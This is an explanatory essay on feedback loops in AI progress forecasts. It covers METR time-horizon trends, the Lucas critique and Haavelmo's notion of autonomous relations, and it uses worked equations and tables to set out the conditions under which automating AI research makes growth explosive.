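# Omitted feedback loops and endogenous responses in AI forecasting models

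## What forecasting models take as given and what they calculate

A forecasting model of AI progress uses assumptions about research, computing power and money to estimate when AI systems will reach certain capabilities, such as doing a month of programming unaided or running a research project from start to finish. The modeller fixes some of those assumptions before the calculation begins. But AI progress may change what the modeller held fixed, by speeding up research, drawing in capital or provoking new laws. If the model leaves out these feedback loops, its forecast can be badly wrong even though it fits all the data so far.

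Two forecasters may start from the same chart, which plots the time horizon of the best AI systems. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself needs. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, which evaluates AI systems, timed people on mostly software and research tasks. They estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025 and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

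Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis are equal multiples. One forecaster takes the growth rate as given and extends the line to predict a date. Another notes that the AIs plotted on the line already write code for their successors, so she calculates the growth rate by assuming that AIs do part of the research, and her forecast is a curve.

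### Inputs, variables and loops

The first forecaster treats the pace of research as an exogenous input, meaning that the modeller fixes its path in advance and nothing in the model can change it. Typing "one doubling every 3.6 months" into a spreadsheet fixes the pace in this way. The second treats it as an endogenous variable, which the model calculates from its other quantities, so next year's doubling time depends on how good this year's AIs are at research. The same quantity can be either, depending on the model. For example, interest rates are exogenous in a household's mortgage budget but endogenous in a central bank's model of the economy.

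A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start. Reinforcing loops amplify a change, as when better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI (the research loop). Balancing loops dampen a change. For example, if AI companies' orders push up the price of chips, each further dollar buys fewer chips.

A reinforcing loop can grow at a constant rate without accelerating. A savings account at a fixed 3% is a reinforcing loop, since interest earns interest, but its growth rate stays at 3%. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a numerical example. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 1% a period. If doubling the inputs doubles the output, growth stays at 1%. If doubling the inputs quadruples the output, growth rises to 2%, and after the next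 doubling to 4%. The AI research loop is explosive if it behaves like the second case rather than the first.

Much of the progress from AI research is in software efficiency (S), which is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. If a new training method reaches last year's performance on half the chips, S has doubled. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by S, so a company that triples its chips while S doubles has six times the effective compute.

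Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work. A programmer who finishes in two days what used to take four has an uplift of 2. But if those four days were half of an eight-day project and the other half goes no faster, the project now takes six days, and its overall uplift is only 1.33.

The second forecaster needs to know uplift, but the chart gives time horizons, which are hard to convert into uplift. In a note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) explains that the conversion requires data on how long people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways when it does need help.

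Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons implied by benchmark scores with those implied by data OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, not from METR's tests of the same models. Even if the ratios are several times too large, a forecasting model that uses benchmark horizons to measure real research ability will probably make the research loop too strong.

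### Constant, lengthening and shortening doubling times

Growth is exponential when every doubling takes the same time, and slower than exponential when each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth is hyperbolic, or explosive, when each doubling time is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so the equation reaches infinity on a definite date.

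World population roughly followed the explosive pattern for a long time. In Forethought's rounded figures, it took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Forethought expects any accelerating process to reach limits eventually, which would make the period of acceleration the lower part of an S-shaped curve.

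All three patterns in the table below start from the November 2026 figures of a 27-hour horizon and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months. The 10% change per doubling is illustrative and isn't anyone's estimate.

| Time elapsed | Each doubling takes 10% longer | Doubling time stays constant | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 220 hours | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| 2 years | 1,100 hours | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |
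| 3 years | 4,200 hours | 28,000 hours | no finite value |

After a year, the highest figure is less than twice the lowest. METR gives the usual error on a measured horizon as a factor of about two in each direction, so a forecaster could not tell from a single new measurement in late 2027 which column matched reality. A year later, the outer columns differ by a factor of more than 30.

Past data are limited evidence of whether growth will stay exponential or become explosive. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did. It also rejects a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, partly because the early stretch looks exponential and tiny differences in the data then yield very different ceilings. A gentle hyperbola poses the same problem, as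 the first row of the table shows. The doubling time has since roughly halved, which is consistent with either the start of explosive growth or a one-off improvement in training methods.

The slope of the trend seems robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

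An upward bend in the time-horizon trend is hard to interpret because equal ratios of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Another argument, which METR considers a good one, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If so, the trend must eventually rise steeply even if research never speeds up, so a forecast can curve upwards without a research feedback loop. How sharply it curves is close to guesswork. METR notes that in one well-known model, this assumption alone can move the arrival date between 2028 and 2050 for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than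 its coding AIs.

### Research, investment and policy

The three responses to AI progress that matter most in these forecasts are changes in research, spending and policy. Leaving one out means making the strong assumption that research, spending or policy would follow the same path regardless of what AI could do.

A model with no feedback loop from AI to research bases its pace of research on the past and assumes that AI's contribution never grows beyond what it was then. This probably makes the forecast too slow. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from an expert workshop that the leading companies already use their best models to build better ones, and that each new generation takes over tasks that used to need a person. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice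 its historical rate and attributed most of the increase to AI.

Researchers disagree about how much the omission matters. The workshop's participants tended to split between those who expected rapid progress to very high automation and those who expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because each view rests on different assumptions about how AI research works. Modellers can also overcorrect for the omission. If AI assistance has already steepened the recent trend, extending that trend and multiplying it by the full AI speed-up counts the same assistance twice.

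*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Extending the recent trend without further acceleration gave July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty was handled. A fuller model, in which automation keeps changing the pace of progress, gave February 2027. The fuller model usually also starts from more capable AIs, so the feedback loop accounts for only part of the difference between the forecasts.

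More capable AI attracts revenue and capital, which pay for more computing power and research. If a model omits this loop, the direction of the error depends on what the modeller assumes about spending instead. A forecast that holds spending at today's level will be too slow for as long as capability keeps attracting more money. A forecast that extends the past growth of spending may be too fast, because it assumes that investment will keep multiplying whether or not the returns arrive and whether or not there are enough chips and power stations to buy. Extending the trend on the time-horizon chart implicitly makes this second assumption, because growth in computing power helped to produce that trend.

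A policy response is a change in law, regulation or a developer's own rules that AI progress or AI incidents cause. A model that omits policy responses assumes that governments and companies will do nothing new, however capable AI becomes. Its forecast is likely to be too early, since pauses, licences and limits on training would slow progress. The direction of the error is not certain, though, because policy, or the expectation of it, can also speed progress up. A government that sees a rival pulling ahead may pay for data centres and approve permits quickly. A company that expects restrictions next year has a reason to train its next model this year.

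If a model omits both the research loop and the policy response, the two errors would offset each other only by luck, because the timing of these effects varies widely. A laboratory can adopt a better algorithm within weeks, while a data centre takes far longer to build, and a law may take years or follow within days of an accident.

### When leaving a loop out is reasonable

Extrapolating the trend works well over short periods. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24, to allow for a possibly faster recent trend, with a range from 15 to 40. By early March a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Yet November's figure of 27 hours is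 well within the range. That figure comes from different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but a forecast that omitted feedback loops was still useful ten months later.

The record is worse for longer-range forecasts. METR's original extrapolation had AIs reaching a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, AIs reach one month around September 2027. Neither calculation includes a feedback loop. Something the earlier extrapolation held constant has changed, but the trend cannot show what. It may be AI's help with research. It could also be companies' heavy spending since 2024 on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. A closely related problem in economics is the Lucas critique, which concerns patterns that break when policy changes.

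A forecaster can also leave a loop out on purpose and say so. Forethought asks only whether automated research would accelerate on technological grounds, sets regulation aside, and adds that the likelihood is lower once everything is considered. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their 2027 forecast, and call for one in the same post. The two are consistent, because a government deciding whether to intervene needs to know what would happen if nobody did. People who later repeat the date without the condition mistakenly present it as a prediction of what will happen.

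The other mistake is to extend a forecast past the point where its own results undermine its inputs. The table's constant-doubling column projects that by late 2028 AIs will complete tasks of 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Naam may be right that benchmark horizons mean little for real research, in which case such AIs would change little. Otherwise, a forecaster who believes this projection cannot also believe that AI research would still be moving at its 2026 pace.

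## The Lucas critique and the AI trends it applies to

In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists used large statistical models to advise governments. They estimated a model's equations from past data, entered a different path for taxes or interest rates, and read off the predicted effect on jobs and prices. The Lucas critique is the argument, made by Lucas (1976) in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, that this method gives no useful information about what a new policy would do, however well the equations fit the past.

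### Lucas's argument

In simplified form, the models Lucas criticised look like this:

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, x, θ) + random shocks

Here x stands for policy and other outside conditions, and θ for fitted coefficients, such as the share of each extra dollar of income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist puts two different paths for x into the equation and keeps θ the same.

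Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions. Households decide how much to spend partly by forecasting their income, and firms decide how much to build partly by forecasting their taxes. Those forecasts depend on government policy, so if the policy changes and people notice, their forecasts and decisions change, which changes θ. A new policy therefore alters both x and θ, but the usual calculation leaves out the change in θ.

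The omitted response can be large, as in one of Lucas's examples, a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The usual method treated any credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a reason to buy now. With the interest and depreciation rates Lucas used, a frequent but always temporary credit has about seven times the effect of one that firms believe is permanent. If the credit is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. These figures are rough because Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he thought more realistic delays would probably lower the ratio somewhat.

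The best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Some economists took it to mean that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, each supplier sees the price of what she sells but not the general price level. When her price rises, she can't tell whether demand for her product has grown or all prices are rising, and only the first is a reason to produce more. She produces more if her price is higher than she would expect from general inflation. Total output therefore rises above normal, and unemployment falls, only when inflation is higher than people expected.

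Suppose that each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and that inflation has averaged 2% for years. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist who plots output against inflation for many such years finds a reliable line and concludes that 6% inflation would raise output by 2%. The government then holds inflation at 6%. Output rises for a while, but once suppliers expect 6%, the line shifts down by the 2% the government hoped to gain, and output returns to normal.

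The slope of the line can change too. Suppose the effect is half a percent because suppliers have learned that half the unexpected variation in their own prices comes from general inflation, so they treat only the other half as a real change in demand. If a new policy triples the variance of general inflation, suppliers will treat only a quarter as real, and the same surprise will have half the effect.

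Despite these problems, Lucas thought short-term forecasting could still work. Forecasters already corrected their equations when recent errors ran in one direction, and this worked because people usually change their habits slowly. There are exceptions. For example, an income tax announced as temporary changes spending habits at once. But success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Likewise, a time-horizon chart that gives a good forecast for next year may be useless for predicting the effects of a tax on computing power.

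### Autonomous relations

Lucas acknowledged that earlier economists had anticipated most of his criticisms. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, imagined someone driving a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed for each position of the gas pedal. The record is accurate and good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it doesn't show how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo called this a relation with very little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction are highly autonomous, because they describe one part of the mechanism whatever happens to the rest. Haavelmo took the term and many of the ideas from a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch.

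A reduced-form trend is a pattern fitted to past data without modelling its causes, like a record of a car's speeds and pedal positions. A structural model is built from causal relations meant to hold when circumstances or policies change, like a description of the car's engine. The line through AI time horizons plotted against release dates is a reduced-form trend, because the passing of time does not itself make AI more capable. Computing power, research staff and spending all grew in particular ways while researchers collected the data. If one of them starts to grow differently, the line may no longer hold.

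Data alone cannot show whether a relation is structural. Haavelmo gave the example of two quantities that each happen to rise along a straight line. Their ratio is constant, so an economist can calculate one from the other perfectly, but predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed one of them requires knowledge of how the system works. Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy from persistence, since a relation with very little autonomy can last for decades if nothing upsets it.

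### What the tests found

Lubik and Surico (2006) call the theoretical validity of the Lucas critique largely uncontested, but note a surprising lack of empirical support. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay and found virtually no evidence that the coefficients of empirical models had shifted as he predicted. The usual test is whether a model's coefficients changed when policy or other conditions did, and they did not change in British data on the demand for money. Favero and Hendry (1992) reviewed such tests and also found little sign of the predicted shifts.

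Economists who took Lucas's advice and built expectations into their models did not always get more stable coefficients. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared small models of the US economy from 1966 to 1997, a period in which the Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates, most notably in 1979. In the forward-looking models, people looked ahead and made the best choice available. A backward-looking model related inflation and output to their past values. The forward-looking models fitted worse, and their coefficients shifted significantly across the known policy changes, while those of the backward-looking model didn't. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the date of the break vary, they found some instability in the backward-looking model too, though the evidence was much weaker. They advise testing every model for stability before using it to choose a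 policy, whatever theory it rests on.

*Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) argues that economic forecasts mostly fail because of unexpected shifts in averages and growth rates, rather than because of the problem Lucas described. After such a shift, a crude rule that next year's growth will equal this year's can be more accurate than a carefully built causal model, because the rule picks up the new rate quickly.

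But Hendry's simulations suggest that the negative test results are weak evidence against Lucas. In an artificial economy with two variables, Hendry reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients that link each period to the next. With 120 observations, standard tests detected the change less than a quarter of the time. Economists could therefore have missed many of the shifts that Lucas predicted. Hendry replies that changes this hard to detect rarely disrupt forecasts, but accepts that they can lead to bad policy advice.

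Hendry's argument gives AI forecasters a reason to watch for changes in growth rates even when nobody's expectations have changed. The fall in the time-horizon doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months is a shift of this kind. Forecasters can cope with it fairly well by refitting the line to recent models, but refitting won't show whether a limit on computing power would slow progress again.

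### How far the analogy with AI goes

Lucas's argument applies closely to investment in AI. Suppose past data show that AI companies' spending on data centres rose by half whenever their revenue doubled. That relation depends on what investors expected to earn, and a government cap on the size of training runs would change those expectations. The tax-credit example also applies almost unchanged. A company that expects a data-centre subsidy to end next year will hurry to build, while one that expects it to last can wait.

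The critique also applies to regulators. In Lucas's essay, the government sets a policy and everyone else responds, but in AI forecasting the government's own response to AI is one of the relations that can shift. A pattern from years when lawmakers saw AI as harmless won't hold once they consider it dangerous. Lawmakers may also respond to the forecast itself.

AI that speeds up research changes the relation between researchers and results by changing the technology of production. For example, a laboratory's 100 researchers might produce 100 useful results a year, until they get an AI that runs their experiments and the total rises to 200. The relation would have changed just as much if the AI had come as a surprise. In Lucas's examples, by contrast, the announcement of a policy can change behaviour before the policy takes effect.

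Lucas treated technology separately in a footnote, where he wrote that technological change also makes coefficients drift and that a random walk, in which each step is unpredictable, probably describes this drift well. The research loop doesn't fit that description because better AI changes the pace of research mostly in one direction. The size of the change depends on the AI's capability, which the forecasting model already calculates.

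Only Lucas's general lesson, that a coefficient estimated under old conditions may fail under new ones, carries over to the research loop. His solution was to model how people form expectations about policy, which is little help here because the modeller mainly needs to know which research tasks AI can do and what still slows the work down. Expectations still matter a little, since managers decide how much computing power to give AI researchers partly by guessing the return.

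### Steady trends and changing inputs

Moore's law is an example of a steady trend that depended on growing effort. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Each researcher contributed far less to the growth rate than before, so the industry hired more of them. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1990 would have been right for many years, but only because the hiring continued. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken longer than the last.

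Growth in computing power sustained the time-horizon trend between 2019 and 2025 in much the same way. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen to the trend if that growth slowed. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, counting only the computing power used for training. Developers improve software efficiency (S) by running experiments, which use computing power of their own (E):

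growth rate of S = k × E^λ ÷ S^β

The constant k sets the overall scale, λ measures how much running more experiments at once speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as S rises.

Suppose E grows at a steady rate. The growth of S speeds up when E^λ rises faster than S^β and slows down when it rises more slowly, so the growth rate of S settles where the two rise equally fast. There, β times the growth rate of S equals λ times the growth rate of E, so S grows at r = λ/β times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with computing power growing as fast as it has, S gets halfway to this balance within months.

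They also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of total computing power, so both grow at the same rate, g. Effective compute then grows at g because of the extra chips, plus r × g because of better software. If each 1% of extra effective compute raises the time horizon by γ%, the result is:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × g

Since γ and r are constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months. A chip shortage also slows software progress, because the experiments behind it need chips.

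The historical data can't confirm this on their own, because computing power and time horizons both followed nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, the situation Haavelmo warned about. So Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same training methods. Doubling the compute raised the time horizon by roughly 37%, and this effect was fairly constant over about four orders of magnitude, as the theory requires, though the gains were somewhat smaller among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families.

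The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing power, in which computing power grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at an 80% success rate the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the tailing-off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer, and AI would reach a one-week horizon seven years late, compared with two in the main forecast.

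These delays depend on the assumption that only computing power limits software research, so extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing. This rules out a software-only explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without extra chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption contestable. Their model applies only if computing power is the main bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins.

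They also added human researchers to the model. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The small difference suggests that leaving out human staff matters little, but it doesn't show the same for AI researchers. The calculation takes staff growth as given, whereas the amount of research AIs can do would rise with the time horizon. The model may therefore be structural enough for questions about chip supply and still fail once AIs do most of the research. Haavelmo made the same point more generally when he called autonomy highly relative.

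### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that time horizons double every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If γ and r had stayed the same, the exponential growth rate of computing power would have had to nearly double. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, so that factor would have had to rise to about 15 to 23. OpenAI's projections contained no such jump. Either the relation between computing power and time horizons or the way horizons are measured has probably changed.

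In January 2026, METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. This may have exaggerated the acceleration in time horizons, but measurement error can also hide some of it. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that outsiders can't check without more data. If so, the long tasks are longer than measured, and horizons have been growing even faster than the chart shows.

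Other evidence suggests that at least part of the acceleration is real. Kwa and colleagues had already noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability, seemingly from the release of the first reasoning models that year. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. This fits Naam's finding that the time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

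If the acceleration came from devoting a larger share of training compute to reinforcement learning, it may be temporary. A company can raise that share from 1% to 50% only once. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow little faster than total training compute, so the doubling time would probably lengthen again even if the supply of chips kept growing as before. If AI's help with research caused the acceleration, the faster pace could last or increase, though METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a model fitted to the recent trend already includes some of that help. Figures on companies' annual reinforcement learning compute would help to distinguish the two explanations.

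## When a feedback loop makes growth explosive

Many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that engineers use computers to design chips, and the new chips run better design tools. Yet Moore's law stayed steady for decades. AI research will behave differently only if its feedback loop is strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.

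The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for a runaway loop in 1965. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and had no doubt it would follow.

Good showed that there would be a loop, but to show that it would be explosive, he also needed a premise about how quickly improvements get harder to find. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and the gains then halve with each generation, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% better than the first one.

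### The threshold for a single loop

The software equation in the previous section related progress to the computing power available for experiments. The simplest model of the research loop has the same form, with research effort, R, in place of computing power:

S′ = g × R^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S′ is the amount by which software efficiency rises per year, g sets the starting pace, and λ and β again stand for how well parallel effort adds up and how fast improvement gets harder. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

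growth rate of S = g × R^λ ÷ S^β

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed staff who get no help from AI. With R set to 1, the growth rate is g ÷ S^β, which falls as S rises. Software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Now suppose AIs do all the research. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers whenever software efficiency doubles, so R rises in step with S. Putting R = S into the equation closes the loop:

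growth rate of S = g × S^(λ−β)

Each time S doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ and the extra difficulty divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the last if β > λ, the same time if β = λ (exponential growth), and less time if λ > β. The closed loop is explosive only in the last case. Since r = λ/β, this condition is equivalent to r > 1, which means that software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

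In the following example, λ is 1, S starts at 1, and software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year (g = ln 3, or about 1.1). The three values of β are close together, and all are plausible.

| β | r | R fixed: S after 4 years | R = S: after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 11 | 19 |
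| 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 18 | 220 | 38,000 |

With β at 0.8 and the loop closed, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 4.6 years. More generally, the equation reaches infinity after 1 ÷ ((λ−β) × g) years, which is a long time if λ is only slightly larger than β or if growth starts slowly.

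With research effort fixed, the choice of β has little effect on S. After one year the values are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and after four years the highest is less than one and a half times the lowest. Once the loop closes, the same choice changes S by a factor of about 2,000 by the fourth year. A forecast can therefore depend heavily on a parameter that has little visible effect on data from before the loop closes.

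The loop also matters when it isn't explosive. With β at 1.25, closing the loop raises the four-year value of S from 4.5 to 19. Proving that r is below 1 therefore rules out explosive growth, but not several years of very fast progress.

The example probably understates the change at the moment of automation, because it starts both cases with the same research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would then immediately become faster whatever the value of r, and r would determine whether the pace kept rising or fell back.

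### Estimating r from past data

Research effort has grown in practice, so modellers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of effort.

Forethought used this approach. From several measurements of language models, it estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months, both for training models and for running them. It used the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than effort, which would put r above 1. On this view, AIs that took over the research could produce dramatically more capable successors within months, without more chips.

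The uncertainty is wide enough to include both outcomes. One measurement, by Epoch AI, put the doubling time for training efficiency at about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. If the central figure corresponded to an r of 1.2, the ends of that interval would correspond to about 1.9 and 0.7, even if the growth of research effort were known exactly. Other kinds of software have improved at very different speeds. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and every four months in the game of Go. In a survey that was not limited to AI, almost half of the families of algorithms hardly improved on large problems.

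Estimates of r are also biased in both directions. Efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of performance, so it leaves out most of the value of doing something new. Forethought suspects that new capabilities have contributed more than efficiency has, in which case r is higher than the efficiency data imply. But researchers also had increasing computing power for experiments over the same years. If that produced much of the progress, dividing by the growth in researchers overstates their contribution, and the true r for AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips is lower. The second bias seems more serious for forecasts of a software-only explosion.

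Even a perfect estimate of r would not determine when the explosion happens, because the date depends on the difference between λ and β, and researchers can infer only their ratio from steady growth. In the example, λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so r is 1.25 and the model reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is still 1.25, but reaching infinity takes 9.1 years. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to see what happens when effort jumps or stalls. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this among the open problems, describing it as measuring the return to research "off the balanced growth path", meaning away from the steady state in which everything grows at a constant rate. Automating research would move a laboratory far from that state.

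### More researchers or better ones

Setting R equal to S assumes that having more AI researchers is equivalent to having better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is implausible because even a thousand novices trying different ideas may all miss the important one.

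The paper's alternative separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Raising efficiency is like adding more AI researchers, while raising capability lets them do work they couldn't do before. A laboratory that only makes its existing AIs more efficient will therefore get less from the loop than the simple equation implies if the remaining tasks still need people, but it could get more if it also makes its AIs more capable.

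The equation also assumes that each improvement helps with research immediately, but developers have to train a new model before they can use it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that once research is fast enough, the length of this development cycle limits how quickly progress can build on itself. In the worked example with β at 0.8, S reaches around 130 after about 2.8 years, and from then on each doubling takes less than three months. If a cycle lasts three months and brings at most one doubling, S instead doubles every three months from that point, so growth is still extremely fast but exponential.

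Forethought treats training time as one of two main obstacles to a software explosion. The other is that a fixed stock of chips limits experiments. It responds to both by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the cycle can get shorter. This is reasonable if laboratories use the savings to finish sooner, but they may prefer to spend the same months training a larger model, which has often been more valuable.

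A loop can also be explosive temporarily. The equation keeps β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, constant, but β may rise as software approaches the limits of what a chip can do. Once β exceeds λ, doubling times start to lengthen again. *Recursive Criticality* allows for this. It also finds that AI developers who share their improvements can have an explosive loop between them even if none of them has one alone.

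### Several loops together

Different kinds of research can support each other in the same way. AI that designs better chips makes more computing power available to software researchers, and AI that raises profits pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled an economy in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. They found that growth becomes explosive if the technological loops and the economic loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In symbols, the condition is:

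f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of the work of producing goods and services that AI does |
| f_S | Share of software research that AI does |
| f_H | Share of hardware research, such as chip design, that AI does |
| f_A | Share of research on all other technology that AI does |
| r_S, r_H, r_A | Returns to research in software, hardware and other technology: how many percent the technology improves for each percent by which research effort grows |
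| α | Capital's share of output: how many percent output rises if the stock of machines, buildings and other capital rises by 1% |

Tracing one change through the economy makes the condition easier to understand. The AI workforce, meaning the amount of work AIs can do, depends on software efficiency, chip quality and spending on chips. Suppose it grows by 1% a year while the number of people stays constant.

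If AI does half of software research, then effort in software research grows by half a percent a year, and software efficiency grows by half of r_S percent, which is the term f_S·r_S. The hardware term works the same way. Both terms add directly to the growth of the AI workforce, because better software and better chips each let a company run more AIs for the same money.

The other two terms work through investment. AI research on general technology raises output, and if people invest a constant share of output, the extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again. With α at one-third, each 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.5% (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …), which is why the formula divides by 1−α. AI that produces ordinary goods also raises output, but only through labour's share, 1−α. The boost from extra capital cancels that factor and leaves f_Y. The extra output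 pays for more chips, which also enlarges the AI workforce.

The four terms add up to the further growth in the AI workforce that results from an initial 1% growth. Growth slows down if the total is 0.9% and speeds up if it is 1.1%.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to make growth explosive can do so together. Suppose a 1% gain leads to a further 0.6% gain through the software loop and a further 0.5% through the hardware loop. With the software loop alone, an initial 1% gain is followed by gains of 0.6%, 0.36% and so on, and the total levels off at about 2.5%. With the hardware loop alone, it levels off at about 2%. When both operate, the initial gain is followed by gains of 1.1%, 1.21% and so on, each larger than the last. A forecaster who tested the loops only one at a time would wrongly conclude that growth could not become explosive.
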